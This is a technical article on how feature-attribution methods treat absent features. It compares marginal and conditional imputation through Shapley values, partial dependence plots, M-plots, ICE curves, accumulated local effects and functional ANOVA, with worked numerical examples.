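# Marginal and conditional treatment of absent features in model explanations: partial dependence plots, M-plots and value functions

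## What it means to leave a feature out of a model

A predictive model is a function fitted to data. It takes the values of several features, such as a loan applicant's age, income and savings, and returns a number, such as the probability that the applicant will default. If the function is a short formula, a reader can see how income affects the result. But many models in use are neural networks or sums of hundreds of decision trees, and a reader can learn very little from their parameters. Explanation methods for these "black-box" models therefore rely only on how the output changes when the input changes. Many of them remove a feature, compare the predictions with and without it, and attribute the difference to that feature. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found 26 published methods that work this way.

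A fitted model $f$ with $d$ inputs usually needs values for all $d$ to make a prediction. To explain a prediction by removing a feature such as income, a method needs the model's prediction when income is unknown. The method therefore treats income as an *absent feature*, one whose value counts as unknown, and gives the model a replacement value, a step known as *imputation*. The two most common kinds of imputation, marginal and conditional, draw replacement values from different distributions. When features are correlated, the two can give different explanations of the same prediction by the same model.

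Let $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ be the input whose prediction needs explaining, $S$ the set of known features and $\bar S$ the set of absent ones. We need a function $F(x_S)$ that represents the model's prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. Covert and colleagues require that $F$ return the model's own prediction $f(x)$ when every feature is known, and that it not change when the true values of the absent features change. Blurring part of an image, a common way to remove it, fails the second requirement because large shapes such as mountains remain visible.

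One could also train a new model for every subset of features, as some early methods did. Twenty features would require more than a million models, and the predictions for the smaller subsets would come from models other than the one being explained. Explanation methods usually instead keep $f$ as it is and choose values for the missing inputs.

### Filling in the absent values

The simplest choice is *baseline imputation*, which replaces the absent features with the values from one fixed reference input $b$:

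$$F(x_S) = f(x_S, b_{\bar S}).$$

Replacing absent features with values from a baseline $b$ takes a single model evaluation, but the result depends on the choice of $b$. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, show how arbitrary the result can be. They use a linear model that includes gender and set the baseline to zero for every feature. For a man's prediction, being male receives an attribution of 0 if the data code "male" as 0, and −10 if they code it as 1, although the two models are equivalent. Using the average as the baseline avoids this problem, but the reference person is then half male and half female.

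Averaging over many replacement values removes the dependence on a single reference. The *marginal expectation* fixes the known features and draws the absent ones from their overall joint distribution $p(x_{\bar S})$, ignoring the known values:

$$F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})] = \int f(x_S, z)\, p(z)\, dz.$$

Capital letters stand for random quantities and small ones for fixed values. The same number results from baseline imputation with a baseline drawn at random from the data, averaged over the draws, which is how Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, describe it. The *conditional expectation* draws the absent features from their distribution given the known ones:

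$$F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S] = \int f(x_S, z)\, p(z \mid x_S)\, dz.$$

The two integrals differ only in the weight that each replacement $z$ receives.

A less common variant of the marginal expectation draws each absent feature separately from its own distribution, so that the weight becomes the product $\prod_{j \in \bar S} p_j(z_j)$. In a table of data with one row per person, a marginal draw copies all the absent features from one row picked at random. This breaks the link between known and absent features but keeps the links among the absent ones. If income and savings are both absent, for example, a high income still tends to come with high savings. A draw from the product picks a new random row for each absent feature, which breaks those links as well. A conditional draw picks only from rows that match the person whose prediction is being explained on the known features.

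*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) illustrates this with a numerical toy example. A moving company scores job applicants on two yes-or-no features, being male and being a good lifter. In the invented applicant pool, 50% are male and good lifters, 40% are male and poor lifters, 10% are neither male nor good lifters, and no one who isn't male is a good lifter. The model returns 1 ("hire") for men who lift well and 0 for everyone else. The baseline is an applicant with neither feature. For an applicant with both features, the four kinds of imputation give these predictions.

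| Known features | Baseline | Marginal | Conditional | Product of single-feature marginals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| male | 0 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| good lifter | 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The difference is clearest in the third row, where the explanation treats only "good lifter" as known. Marginal imputation draws gender from the whole pool, so one draw in ten produces a good lifter who is not male. The pool contains no such person, and the model returns 0 for this input, so the average is 0.90. Conditional imputation draws gender from the good lifters, who are all male, so the average is 1. An input that the data distribution rules out or makes very unlikely, such as a good lifter who is not male, is called an *off-manifold input*. Researchers disagree about whether averaging over such inputs does harm. The first row, where nothing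 is known, shows how marginal draws differ from product draws. A marginal draw takes the features jointly and yields a man who lifts well half the time, whereas a product draw takes them independently and yields one with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

Marginal and conditional expectations coincide whenever the known features are independent of the absent ones, because then $p(z \mid x_S) = p(z)$. For the two to agree on every subset and for every model, the features must all be mutually independent. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write that the two agree only in that case, which is slightly too strong because a particular model may need less. For a linear model, it is enough that the known values leave the means of the absent features unchanged. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and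 Cooperative Game Theory*, prove that the marginal expectation of a linear model equals its prediction with the absent features set to their means, so marginal imputation gives the same result as baseline imputation with those means.

### Names that mislead

Researchers use several names for each of these averages, and some names refer to more than one of them. The marginal expectation is also called *interventional* and the conditional expectation *observational*. These terms come from the study of causality, which distinguishes seeing that a variable has a value from setting it to that value. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) applied this distinction to absent features in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. An analyst who sees that a person has a high income can infer something about their savings, but typing a high income into the model's input leaves the savings field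 unchanged. The marginal expectation describes the second case. The intervention changes only the model's input, so the marginal expectation doesn't describe what would happen if the person's income really rose.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) use the same pair of terms in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. But *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses "interventional" only for draws that follow the causal relations among the features, and calls plain marginal draws "random". Because the meaning of "interventional" varies, a reader needs to check the formula. "Marginal" and "conditional" are safer terms, and according to *shapr* (2025), a software package paper, they are now common.

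The word "marginal" can also be confusing. Merrick and Taly use "joint-marginal" for the product of single-feature distributions, which is the only version that discards the joint distribution. The M-plot, a graph of a model's average prediction against one feature, uses the conditional distribution, although the M is short for "marginal". Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, says the name comes from the plot ignoring the other features, which amounts to using the joint distribution of the outcome and the plotted feature after averaging out the rest. Apley adds that some software uses "marginal plot" for the partial dependence plot, which does use the marginal distribution. In game theory, a "marginal contribution" is the amount by which a total changes when one more player joins, a sense related to the economist's marginal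 cost and not to either distribution.

### Coalitions and Shapley values

A rule for imputation gives every subset of the $d$ features a prediction. That makes $2^d$ predictions, too many to read. Cooperative game theory offers a way to condense them, which was devised for dividing what players earn together. Chen and Covert's survey uses the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work, and which wants to pay each of them a fair share. For models, the features are the players. A *coalition* $S$ is the set of features treated as known, and a *value function* $v$ gives every coalition a number, here the expected prediction when only those features are known: $v(S) = F(x_S)$.

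The *Shapley value* of feature $i$ is its average marginal contribution:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $d$ features. The weight looks forbidding but has a plain meaning. Suppose the features become known one at a time, in a random order. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in the prediction at the moment feature $i$ becomes known, over all orders. Some authors subtract the average prediction from $v$ so that the empty coalition is worth zero; the constant cancels in the difference and the result stays the same.

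The formula's appeal rests on a theorem. It is the only way of dividing the total that satisfies four axioms:

- *Efficiency*: the values of all the features add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, the difference between the prediction and its starting point.
- *Symmetry*: two features that make the same contribution to every coalition receive the same value.
- *Dummy*: a feature that never changes the value of any coalition receives zero.
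- *Linearity*: the values for a weighted sum of two value functions are the same weighted sum of the values for each.

All four axioms concern $v$, and the theorem does not specify how to obtain $v$ from $f$. Sundararajan and Najmi's central complaint is that researchers cite the uniqueness result to support methods that disagree with one another because each starts from a different value function.

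In the moving company example, the Shapley values depend on how absent features are treated. Under marginal imputation, "male" adds 0.50 − 0.50 = 0 if it comes first and 1 − 0.90 = 0.10 if it comes second. Its Shapley value is the average over these two orders, 0.05, and "good lifter" receives the remaining 0.45. Conditional imputation gives "male" 0.028 and "good lifter" 0.472, the product of single-feature marginals gives 0.075 and 0.475, and the baseline gives 0.5 to each.

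Merrick and Taly find the unequal splits hard to reconcile with the spirit of Symmetry, since the model treats its two inputs alike and the applicant is both male and a good lifter. Janzing and colleagues respond to a similar example by noting that the values explain how far a prediction lies from the average. A feature contributes more to that distance when its value is farther from its own mean. Nine in ten applicants are male and only half are good lifters, so on this reading lifting should get more credit. The reply seems right for any method that uses the average prediction as its starting point, though it means that the values depend on the applicant pool as well as the model.

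All of this concerns *local* explanation, which accounts for one prediction at one input. A *global* explanation describes the model's behaviour across the whole data distribution. The same method can produce either kind if the value function is changed. For example, Fumagalli and colleagues define a global version in which $v(S)$ is the variance of $F(X_S)$ over the data, and another in which it is the negative of the expected prediction error. $F$ depends on the imputation rule in every case, so global explanations also require a choice between marginal and conditional imputation.

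### A mismatch in the original SHAP

The best-known method of this family is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) defined it with the conditional expectation but computed the marginal one as an approximation, and that mismatch began the dispute over which average is right. They first assumed that the features are independent, which makes the conditional expectation equal to the marginal one. They then offered the option of also assuming that the model is linear, which replaces the average over absent features with a single prediction at their means. Each step is exact if its assumption holds, but real features are seldom independent.

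Janzing and colleagues concluded that the marginal approximation was the right quantity all along and warned against attempts to "improve" it. The work behind *shapr* treats it as a defect. Practice is also divided. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, whereas Covert and colleagues noted in 2020 that the SHAP software used the marginal version by default.

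### A running example

A model with two features is enough to show where the two averages part. Take

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 2x_2 + x_1 x_2,$$

with both features normally distributed, mean 0 and variance 1, and with a correlation of 0.8 between them. It is a special case of a model that Fumagalli and colleagues work out in general form. The second feature has twice the weight of the first, and the product term makes the effect of each depend on the value of the other.

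The point to explain is $(1, 1)$, where the model predicts 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. The average prediction over the data is 0.8, because the first two terms average to zero and the average of $x_1 x_2$ is the correlation. Marginal and conditional Shapley values both divide the same difference of 3.2 between the two features. They differ in how they handle the cases where only one feature is known. If $x_1 = 1$ is known and $x_2$ is absent, marginal imputation draws $x_2$ from the full normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Conditional imputation draws it from a narrower one with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.6, because a person with a high first feature probably has a high second one too.

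## Partial dependence plots and M-plots

When only $x_1 = 1$ is known in the running example, marginal imputation gives $x_2$ an average of 0 and conditional imputation an average of 0.8. The marginal expectation is therefore 1 + 0 + 0 = 1, and the conditional expectation is 1 + 1.6 + 0.8 = 3.4. Repeating the calculation for every value of $x_1$ and plotting the results gives the *partial dependence (PD) plot* for the marginal expectation and the *M-plot* for the conditional expectation.

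Friedman (2001) introduced the PD plot in *Greedy function approximation*, a paper on boosting, which builds a model by adding up many small decision trees. A graph can show a function of one or two variables but not of ten, so Friedman proposed looking at a fitted model through small subsets of its inputs. For a subset $S$, usually a single feature, the two plots show the marginal and conditional expectations as functions of the known features:

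$$\mathrm{PD}_S(x_S) = \int f(x_S, z)\,p(z)\,dz, \qquad \mathrm{M}_S(x_S) = \int f(x_S, z)\,p(z \mid x_S)\,dz.$$

To find the height of the PD curve at an income of 30,000 from a table of loan applicants, an analyst sets every applicant's income to 30,000, leaves the other columns unchanged, runs the model on each edited row and averages the predictions. For the M-plot, the analyst averages the model's predictions only for applicants whose income is already close to 30,000.

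Moving from 30,000 to 40,000 on the PD plot compares the same applicants with two different values in one field, while the same move on the M-plot compares two different groups of people. The richer group probably also has more savings and is older on average.

If the model is accurate, $f(x)$ equals the average outcome $Y$ for people with features $x$. Richman and Wüthrich (2023), in *Conditional Expectation Network for SHAP*, point out that the conditional expectation shown in an M-plot is then $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S = x_S]$, the average outcome among people with those known values. An analyst can therefore check an M-plot for income against the default rate in each income band. The analyst cannot check a PD curve this way, because nobody observed what happens when all applicants report the same income.

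### The two curves in the running example

In the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 2x_2 + x_1x_2$, averaging over all values of $x_2$ replaces $x_2$ with 0, so the partial dependence curve is $x_1$. Averaging only over data points with a given $x_1$ replaces $x_2$ with $0.8x_1$, because the correlation is 0.8, so the M-plot curve is $2.6x_1 + 0.8x_1^2$.

| Term of the model | Contribution to PD curve of $x_1$ | Contribution to M-plot of $x_1$ |
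|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |
| $2x_2$ | 0 | $1.6x_1$ |
| $x_1x_2$ | 0 | $0.8x_1^2$ |
| Sum | $x_1$ | $2.6x_1 + 0.8x_1^2$ |

The PD curve is a straight line with slope 1. The M-plot is a parabola because it has two extra terms, $1.6x_1$ and $0.8x_1^2$. The term $1.6x_1$ appears because people with a high $x_1$ tend to have a high $x_2$, to which the model gives a weight of 2. It does not reflect how the model uses $x_1$. The term $0.8x_1^2$ comes from the interaction $x_1x_2$, which tends to be positive when $x_1$ is far from zero in either direction, since $x_2$ usually has the same sign.

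The parabola rises again to the left of $x_1 = -1.625$, although the average over all data points falls steadily in that direction.

Dropping the interaction isolates the first of these reasons. For $f = x_1 + 2x_2$, the PD curve of $x_1$ still has slope 1, while the M-plot has slope 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.6. For $x_2$, the PD curve has slope 2 and the M-plot has slope 2.8. Someone who saw only the two M-plots would conclude that the features matter about equally, even though the model gives $x_2$ twice the weight of $x_1$.

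Statisticians know this effect from regression as *omitted-variable bias*, and Apley uses that name for the flaw in M-plots. Suppose an outcome follows $Y = \beta_1X_1 + \beta_2X_2 + \text{noise}$ and an analyst fits a straight line to $Y$ using $X_1$ alone. In a large sample the slope is

$$\beta_1 + \beta_2\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X_1, X_2)}{\mathrm{Var}(X_1)},$$

which is again 2.6 when the coefficients are 1 and 2 and the correlation is 0.8. An M-plot amounts to such a regression, with the model's prediction as the outcome. The word "bias" assumes that the analyst wants $\beta_1$. For guessing the outcome of a person about whom only $x_1$ is known, 2.6 is the correct slope and 1 would be a poor choice.

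### ICE curves and what the average hides

A PD plot averages the predictions after changing one feature's value in every row. Without the averaging, there is one curve per row, the *individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve*, which shows the prediction for one data point as one feature varies and the others keep their actual values. The PD curve is the average of these curves. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2014) introduced ICE curves under that name. "Conditional" here means only that the other features stay at one row's values, so ICE curves belong with the marginal expectation despite their name.

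In the running example, the ICE curve of a data point with $x_2 = a$ is the line $2a + (1 + a)x_1$. Its slope averages 1, which is the slope of the PD curve, but varies widely between points. For the roughly 16% of data points with $a < -1$, the prediction falls as $x_1$ grows, even though the PD curve rises.

Averaging can hide an effect completely. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 data points from

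$$Y = 0.2X_1 - 5X_2 + 10X_2\,\mathbb{1}[X_3 \ge 0] + \text{noise},$$

with all three features independent and uniform between −1 and 1. The slope of $X_2$ is +5 when $X_3$ is positive or zero and −5 when it is negative. They fitted a boosted tree model and drew the PD plot for $X_2$, which was nearly flat, as if the feature did not matter. The ICE curves formed two bundles, one rising and one falling. An M-plot would have been no better, because the two averages coincide when the features are independent.

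Goldstein and colleagues also give a less extreme example with real data. It uses a random forest (an average of many decision trees, each grown on a random sample of the data) to predict median home prices in Boston neighbourhoods. The PD curve for the age of the homes is largely flat, with perhaps a slight decline, but some of the ICE curves rise. Goldstein and colleagues coloured the curves by the number of rooms and found that predicted prices tended to rise with age in neighbourhoods with larger homes and to fall in the others.

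In *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) call this loss of information *aggregation bias*. In their model of hourly bicycle rentals, the PD curve for the hour of the day blends the pattern for working days with the pattern for other days. To address this, they split the data into regions within which the ICE curves have similar shapes and draw one PD curve for each region.

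Friedman had already suggested a smaller version of this check, in which the curves for a few randomly chosen rows are drawn and compared with the average. The check is worth making routinely because a PD curve alone doesn't show whether the individual curves it averages agree.

### Friedman's reason for preferring partial dependence

Friedman considered the conditional average as an alternative in the same paper and rejected it. His argument concerns two special forms of model. The chosen features and the remaining ones contribute separate terms in the first, $f = g(x_S) + h(x_{\bar S})$, and separate factors in the second, $f = g(x_S)\,h(x_{\bar S})$.

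| Form of the model | PD function | M-plot function |
|---|---|---|
| $g(x_S) + h(x_{\bar S})$ | $g(x_S) + \mathbb{E}[h(X_{\bar S})]$ | $g(x_S) + \mathbb{E}[h(X_{\bar S}) \mid x_S]$ |
| $g(x_S)\,h(x_{\bar S})$ | $g(x_S)\,\mathbb{E}[h(X_{\bar S})]$ | $g(x_S)\,\mathbb{E}[h(X_{\bar S}) \mid x_S]$ |

The expectation is a fixed number in the PD column, so the curve has the shape of $g$, but in the other column it varies with $x_S$ and distorts that shape. Friedman writes that partial dependence gives "a complete description" of how the model varies with the chosen features in these two cases, whereas the conditional average "would not evaluate to the corresponding term or factor" unless the two groups of features are independent. Friedman doesn't mention a constant here. Apley states more exactly that the PD curve of an additive model recovers the true term "up to an additive constant".

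The running example has the second form in disguise, because

$$x_1 + 2x_2 + x_1x_2 = (x_1 + 2)(x_2 + 1) - 2.$$

Since $x_2 + 1$ averages 1 over the data, the PD curve is $(x_1 + 2) - 2 = x_1$, which recovers the first factor exactly. On the M-plot, the second factor averages $0.8x_1 + 1$, so the curve is a parabola. The two curves meet at $x_1 = -2$ because the first factor is zero there, making the prediction −2 whatever the value of $x_2$.

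For additive models, the recovery property means that the PD plot fully describes the feature's effect, because all ICE curves have the same shape and differ only in height. For multiplicative models, "a complete description" is an overstatement. Apart from the constant, each ICE curve in the running example is the factor $x_1 + 2$ times that data point's own multiplier $x_2 + 1$, and a negative multiplier inverts the curve. The PD plot recovers the factor but doesn't show how the multipliers vary across data points.

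If the multipliers average to zero, the PD plot also fails to recover the factor. Apley shows that when $f = x_1x_2$ and the features are standard normal, each feature's PD curve is flat at zero. Apley also doubts that recovering a factor is desirable when the features depend on each other.

Most fitted models have neither form exactly. For these, Friedman claims only that the PD plot captures the influence of the chosen features more completely the closer the model is to one of the two forms. The argument assumes that the reader wants to learn the form of $f$. It is weak for someone who wants to know which predictions go with which incomes in the population.

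### Accumulated local effects

A PD plot evaluates the model on edited rows, some of which may be off-manifold inputs. One might try to avoid them by cutting each ICE curve down to the values that are plausible for that row before averaging. Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, notes that this pushes the result towards the M-plot, because each part of the curve then averages over a different group of rows. Apley's solution is to keep the restriction to plausible rows but to average changes in the prediction instead of the predictions themselves. The result is the *accumulated local effects (ALE) plot*. To draw one for a feature $x_1$:

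1. Divide the range of $x_1$ into short intervals, for example so that each contains the same number of data points.
2. For every data point in an interval, compute two predictions, one with $x_1$ moved to the upper end of the interval and one with $x_1$ moved to the lower end. The other features keep their actual values. Subtract the second prediction from the first.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
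4. Add up the averages from left to right, which gives the height of the curve at the end of each interval.
5. Shift the whole curve up or down so that its average over the data is zero.

For a smooth model and ever shorter intervals, the procedure approaches

$$\mathrm{ALE}_1(x_1) = \int_{x_{\min}}^{x_1} \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}(X_1, X_2) \,\Big|\, X_1 = z\right] dz - \text{constant}.$$

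In the running example, the derivative of the model with respect to $x_1$ is $1 + x_2$. Its average among data points with $x_1 = z$ is $1 + 0.8z$, and integrating this average from 0 to $x_1$ gives $x_1 + 0.4x_1^2$. Centring then subtracts 0.4. Without centring, all three curves pass through zero at $x_1 = 0$, which makes them easy to compare.

| $x_1$ | PD | M-plot | ALE (before centring) |
|---|---|---|---|
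| −2 | −2 | −2 | −0.4 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.8 | −0.6 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 8.4 | 3.6 |

The term $1.6x_1$, which dominated the M-plot, is gone. For each person in the interval from 0.9 to 1.1, we subtract the prediction at $x_1 = 0.9$ from the prediction at $x_1 = 1.1$, keeping $x_2$ fixed. The term $2x_2$ is the same in both predictions and cancels, which leaves a difference of $0.2(1 + x_2)$, or about 0.36 on average. The M-plot rises by 0.84 over the same interval because it averages before subtracting, so it compares people at 1.1 with different people at 0.9, whose $x_2$ is lower on average.

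The slope of the M-plot splits accordingly into two parts:

$$\frac{d}{dx_1}\mathrm{M}_1(x_1) = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1} \,\Big|\, X_1 = x_1\right] + \int f(x_1, x_2)\,\frac{\partial p(x_2 \mid x_1)}{\partial x_1}\,dx_2.$$

The first part is the model's response to $x_1$ among the people at that point, which equals $1 + 0.8x_1$ in the running example. The second, $1.6 + 0.8x_1$, arises because the distribution of $x_2$ shifts as $x_1$ changes. ALE keeps the first part and discards the second. Apley compares this to taking paired differences in statistics, where each subject is measured twice so that whatever stays constant about the subject cancels.

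If the model is additive, the subtraction removes the other features' terms, and ALE recovers the true term up to a constant, just as PD does. With an interaction, ALE and PD differ. Grömping derives PD, M-plot and ALE curves for a linear model with an interaction and two correlated normal features, where ALE retains exactly half of the M-plot's quadratic term. Grömping considers this a serious fault, on the view that the plotted effect of $x_1$ should not depend on how strongly $x_1$ and $x_2$ are correlated. On the same view, if this dependence is acceptable in ALE, the M-plot's mixing of effects should be acceptable too.

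Apley had anticipated the objection with the case $f = x_1x_2$, where the ALE curve is a parabola and the PD curve is flat. When the correlation is strong and positive, increasing $x_1$ raises the prediction for most people with a high $x_1$ and lowers it for most people with a low $x_1$, and the parabola reflects this. Apley still calls the debate "largely academic", since nobody should interpret the curve of a single feature by itself when the interaction is strong.

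Grömping's comparison with the M-plot seems to me too harsh on ALE in one respect, if the aim is to describe the model's response. Each slope on the ALE curve is the model's average response to $x_1$ among people who have values near that point, whereas the extra $1.6x_1$ in the M-plot is not a response to $x_1$. But each interval averages over different people, so the ALE curve's rise from −2 to 2 is not the change that the model would predict for any one group moved across that range. Apley similarly warns against reading the curve as the result of varying one feature over its full range with the others fixed.

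ALE also requires less computation. With $n$ data points, it takes $2n$ model evaluations for one feature, regardless of the number of intervals, while a PD curve drawn at $K$ points takes $Kn$.

### The three curves on simulated data

The calculations so far use a known formula for the model, but Apley compared the curves on a model fitted to data, where errors in the fit also matter. The simulation used 200 data points scattered closely around the line $x_2 = x_1$, with normal noise of standard deviation 0.05 added to each feature. The outcome was exactly $Y = X_1 + X_2^2$, so the true effect of the first feature is linear and that of the second is quadratic. Apley fitted a single decision tree with 100 end nodes, close to the best size according to cross-validation, and drew all three curves for both features.

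The ALE curves lay close to the true line and the true parabola. The M-plots of the two features nearly coincided, as the formula implies. Because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are almost equal throughout the data, both M-plots come close to $x + x^2$. The PD curves were wrong in a different way. The curve for $x_1$ was much too high near $x_1 = 0.2$ because it averaged over combinations of a low $x_1$ and a high $x_2$, which do not occur in the data and for which the tree's predictions were far too large. The curve for $x_2$ was too low at small values for a similar reason.

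In a second simulation, Apley added noise to the outcome, replaced the tree with a small neural network and repeated the exercise on 50 new data sets. The ALE curves were close to the truth every time, but many of the PD curves were too inaccurate to be useful. Apley left out the M-plot, having judged it unsuitable after the first simulation.

The results are convincing about M-plots, whose error follows from their definition and would remain even with a perfect model. The case against PD plots is narrower, because the true function is additive and its own PD curve would have been correct. The errors came from evaluating the tree and the networks in regions where they had no training data. Because the true function is additive, the results also don't cover the situation in which Grömping criticizes ALE.

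Grömping compared PD and ALE curves in simulations with 2,000 data points, a true function with an interaction, and feature correlations of −0.9, 0 and 0.9. With correctly specified linear models, both curves matched their theoretical shapes almost perfectly. Random forests gave good PD and ALE curves when the features were uncorrelated. At a correlation of −0.9, one forest produced a nearly flat PD curve where the theoretical one rises. The ALE curve for the same forest rose in the middle of the range, with roughly the slope of the underlying function, and fell slightly at the edges.

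Grömping still prefers PD plots on conceptual grounds, but recommends a stratified version when features are strongly correlated. The stratified version divides the data by the correlated feature, for instance into quarters, and averages the ICE curves within each part, using only the values of the plotted feature that occur in that part.

Apley also gives an example with real data, a neural network that predicts hourly bicycle rentals in Washington from 11 features. For the "feels-like" temperature, the ALE curve rises up to about 26 °C and then falls, while the PD curve keeps rising beyond 40 °C. Apley prefers the ALE curve because few people enjoy cycling in such heat. That is plausible, but with real data there is no true curve to compare against, so the example mainly shows how much the choice of plot can matter for the same model.

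### Both averages for an insurance model

Richman and Wüthrich draw the PD curve and the M-plot side by side for a single model. They call the M-plot a "marginal conditional expectation plot". The model is a neural network that predicts how often holders of French motor insurance make a claim, and the data cover 678,007 policies. Its features include the driver's age and bonus-malus level, a percentage that falls as a driver goes without claims and rises after accidents.

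They describe the two curves for the bonus-malus level as "fairly similar". For the driver's age, they describe the curves as "quite different" at young ages but do not quantify the gap. The curves differ there because age and bonus-malus level are related. No driver under 25 in the data has the lowest bonus-malus level of 50%, which takes years of careful driving to reach. The PD curve at age 20 assigns that age to every policyholder, including the many at the 50% level. The M-plot at age 20 averages only over drivers of about that age, with their actual bonus-malus levels.

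The running example offers a likely explanation for why one pair of curves agrees much better than the other. An M-plot also picks up the effects of other features, to a degree that depends on their weight in the model. In the example, the weaker feature's slope grew from 1 to 2.6, while the stronger one's grew only from 2 to 2.8. In the insurance model, the bonus-malus level is by far the most important feature. Averaging it out raises the prediction error on new data by 4.5%, compared with 6.7% when all features are absent. Its M-plot can therefore pick up little of the effect of age, while the M-plot for age can pick up much of the effect of the bonus-malus level.

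Richman and Wüthrich favour the M-plot here and point out that it follows the observed claim frequencies at each age quite well. Any accurate model would produce this agreement, because its M-plot is the average outcome at each age. The match confirms that the curve is a good summary of how claims vary with age among these policyholders. But the curve doesn't show how much of the variation in the network's predictions is due to age and how much is due to young drivers' bonus-malus levels.

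## How the two plots become value functions

A PD plot or an M-plot fixes which features are known and varies their values. Explaining a single prediction requires keeping the values fixed and varying which features are known. In the running example, the prediction to explain is at $(1, 1)$. The height of the PD curve at $x_1 = 1$ is 1, which is also the marginal value of the coalition $\{1\}$. The height of the M-plot there is 3.4, which is the conditional value of the same coalition.

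The same holds for every coalition and every point. With the input $x$ fixed, the two value functions are

$$v_x^{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathrm{PD}_S(x_S), \qquad v_x^{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathrm{M}_S(x_S).$$

Expected predictions can be arranged in a table with one row for every possible input and one column for every coalition. A plot shows one column, and a value function is one row. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, keep the whole table by leaving the input random, so each coalition's value is a random variable.

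At the point $(1, 1)$, the row has four entries. The value for $\{2\}$ comes from the curves of $x_2$, which are $2x_2$ for the PD plot and $2.8x_2 + 0.8x_2^2$ for the M-plot.

| Known features | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 3.4 |
| $x_2$ | 2 | 3.6 |
| both | 4 | 4 |

The Shapley value of $x_1$ is the average of what it adds when it becomes known first and what it adds when it becomes known second. Under marginal imputation, these contributions are 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and 4 − 2 = 2, so $x_1$ gets 1.1 and $x_2$ gets the remaining 2.1. Under conditional imputation, they are 2.6 and 0.4, so $x_1$ gets 1.5 and $x_2$ gets 1.7. So $x_2$ gets nearly twice as much credit as $x_1$ under marginal imputation, but the two features are almost equal under conditional imputation, as in the M-plots.

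Anyone who has both plots, the average prediction and the prediction itself can work out the Shapley values of a two-feature model by hand. Plots are not enough for larger models. With ten features, for example, there are 1,024 coalitions, and plots of one or two features cover only 55 of them.

### Pure effects

The values of different coalitions overlap, because the value of $\{1, 2\}$ includes whatever $x_1$ and $x_2$ contribute separately. Statisticians separate such contributions with the *functional ANOVA* (for "analysis of variance"), which writes a function as a sum with one term for every set of features:

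$$f(x) = \sum_{S \subseteq N} f_S(x_S).$$

The construction starts with the average prediction, $f_\emptyset = F(x_\emptyset)$. Each further term is the expected prediction for its coalition minus all the terms for smaller coalitions inside it:

$$f_S(x_S) = F(x_S) - \sum_{T \subsetneq S} f_T(x_T) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S| - |T|}\, F(x_T).$$

Substituting the recursion into itself gives the right-hand form. For a pair, this is $F(x_1, x_2) - F(x_1) - F(x_2) + F(x_\emptyset)$. The average is added back because subtracting the two single-feature predictions removes it twice. For three features, the formula subtracts the predictions for the three pairs, adds back those for the three single features and subtracts the average.

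This term is the *pure effect* of $S$, which is what the features in $S$ jointly contribute beyond the contributions of all their smaller subsets. Mathematicians call the alternating sum the Möbius transform, and game theorists call its terms Harsanyi dividends. Fumagalli and colleagues apply it to baseline, marginal and conditional imputation and obtain three functional ANOVAs of the same model. The next table shows these ANOVAs for the running example, with the feature means (0, 0) as the baseline.

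| Pure effect at (1, 1) | Baseline | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (starting point) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 0.2 | 2.6 |
| $x_2$ | 2 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ together | 1 | 1.8 | −2.2 |
| Sum | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The baseline column contains the three terms of the formula $x_1 + 2x_2 + x_1x_2$. Like the expected predictions behind them, the marginal and conditional columns agree when the features are independent, and the baseline and marginal columns agree when the model is linear. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that, if the features are independent, the baseline and marginal columns also agree for models with products such as $x_1x_2$, as long as no feature appears twice in the same product. With a correlation of zero, the running example would therefore have the pure effects 1, 2 and 1 in all three columns.

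At a correlation of 0.8, the marginal and baseline columns differ only because of the empty coalition. When both features are absent, the marginal method draws their values from the same row of data, so their product averages 0.8 instead of 0. This lowers each feature's Shapley value by 0.4 compared with the baseline.

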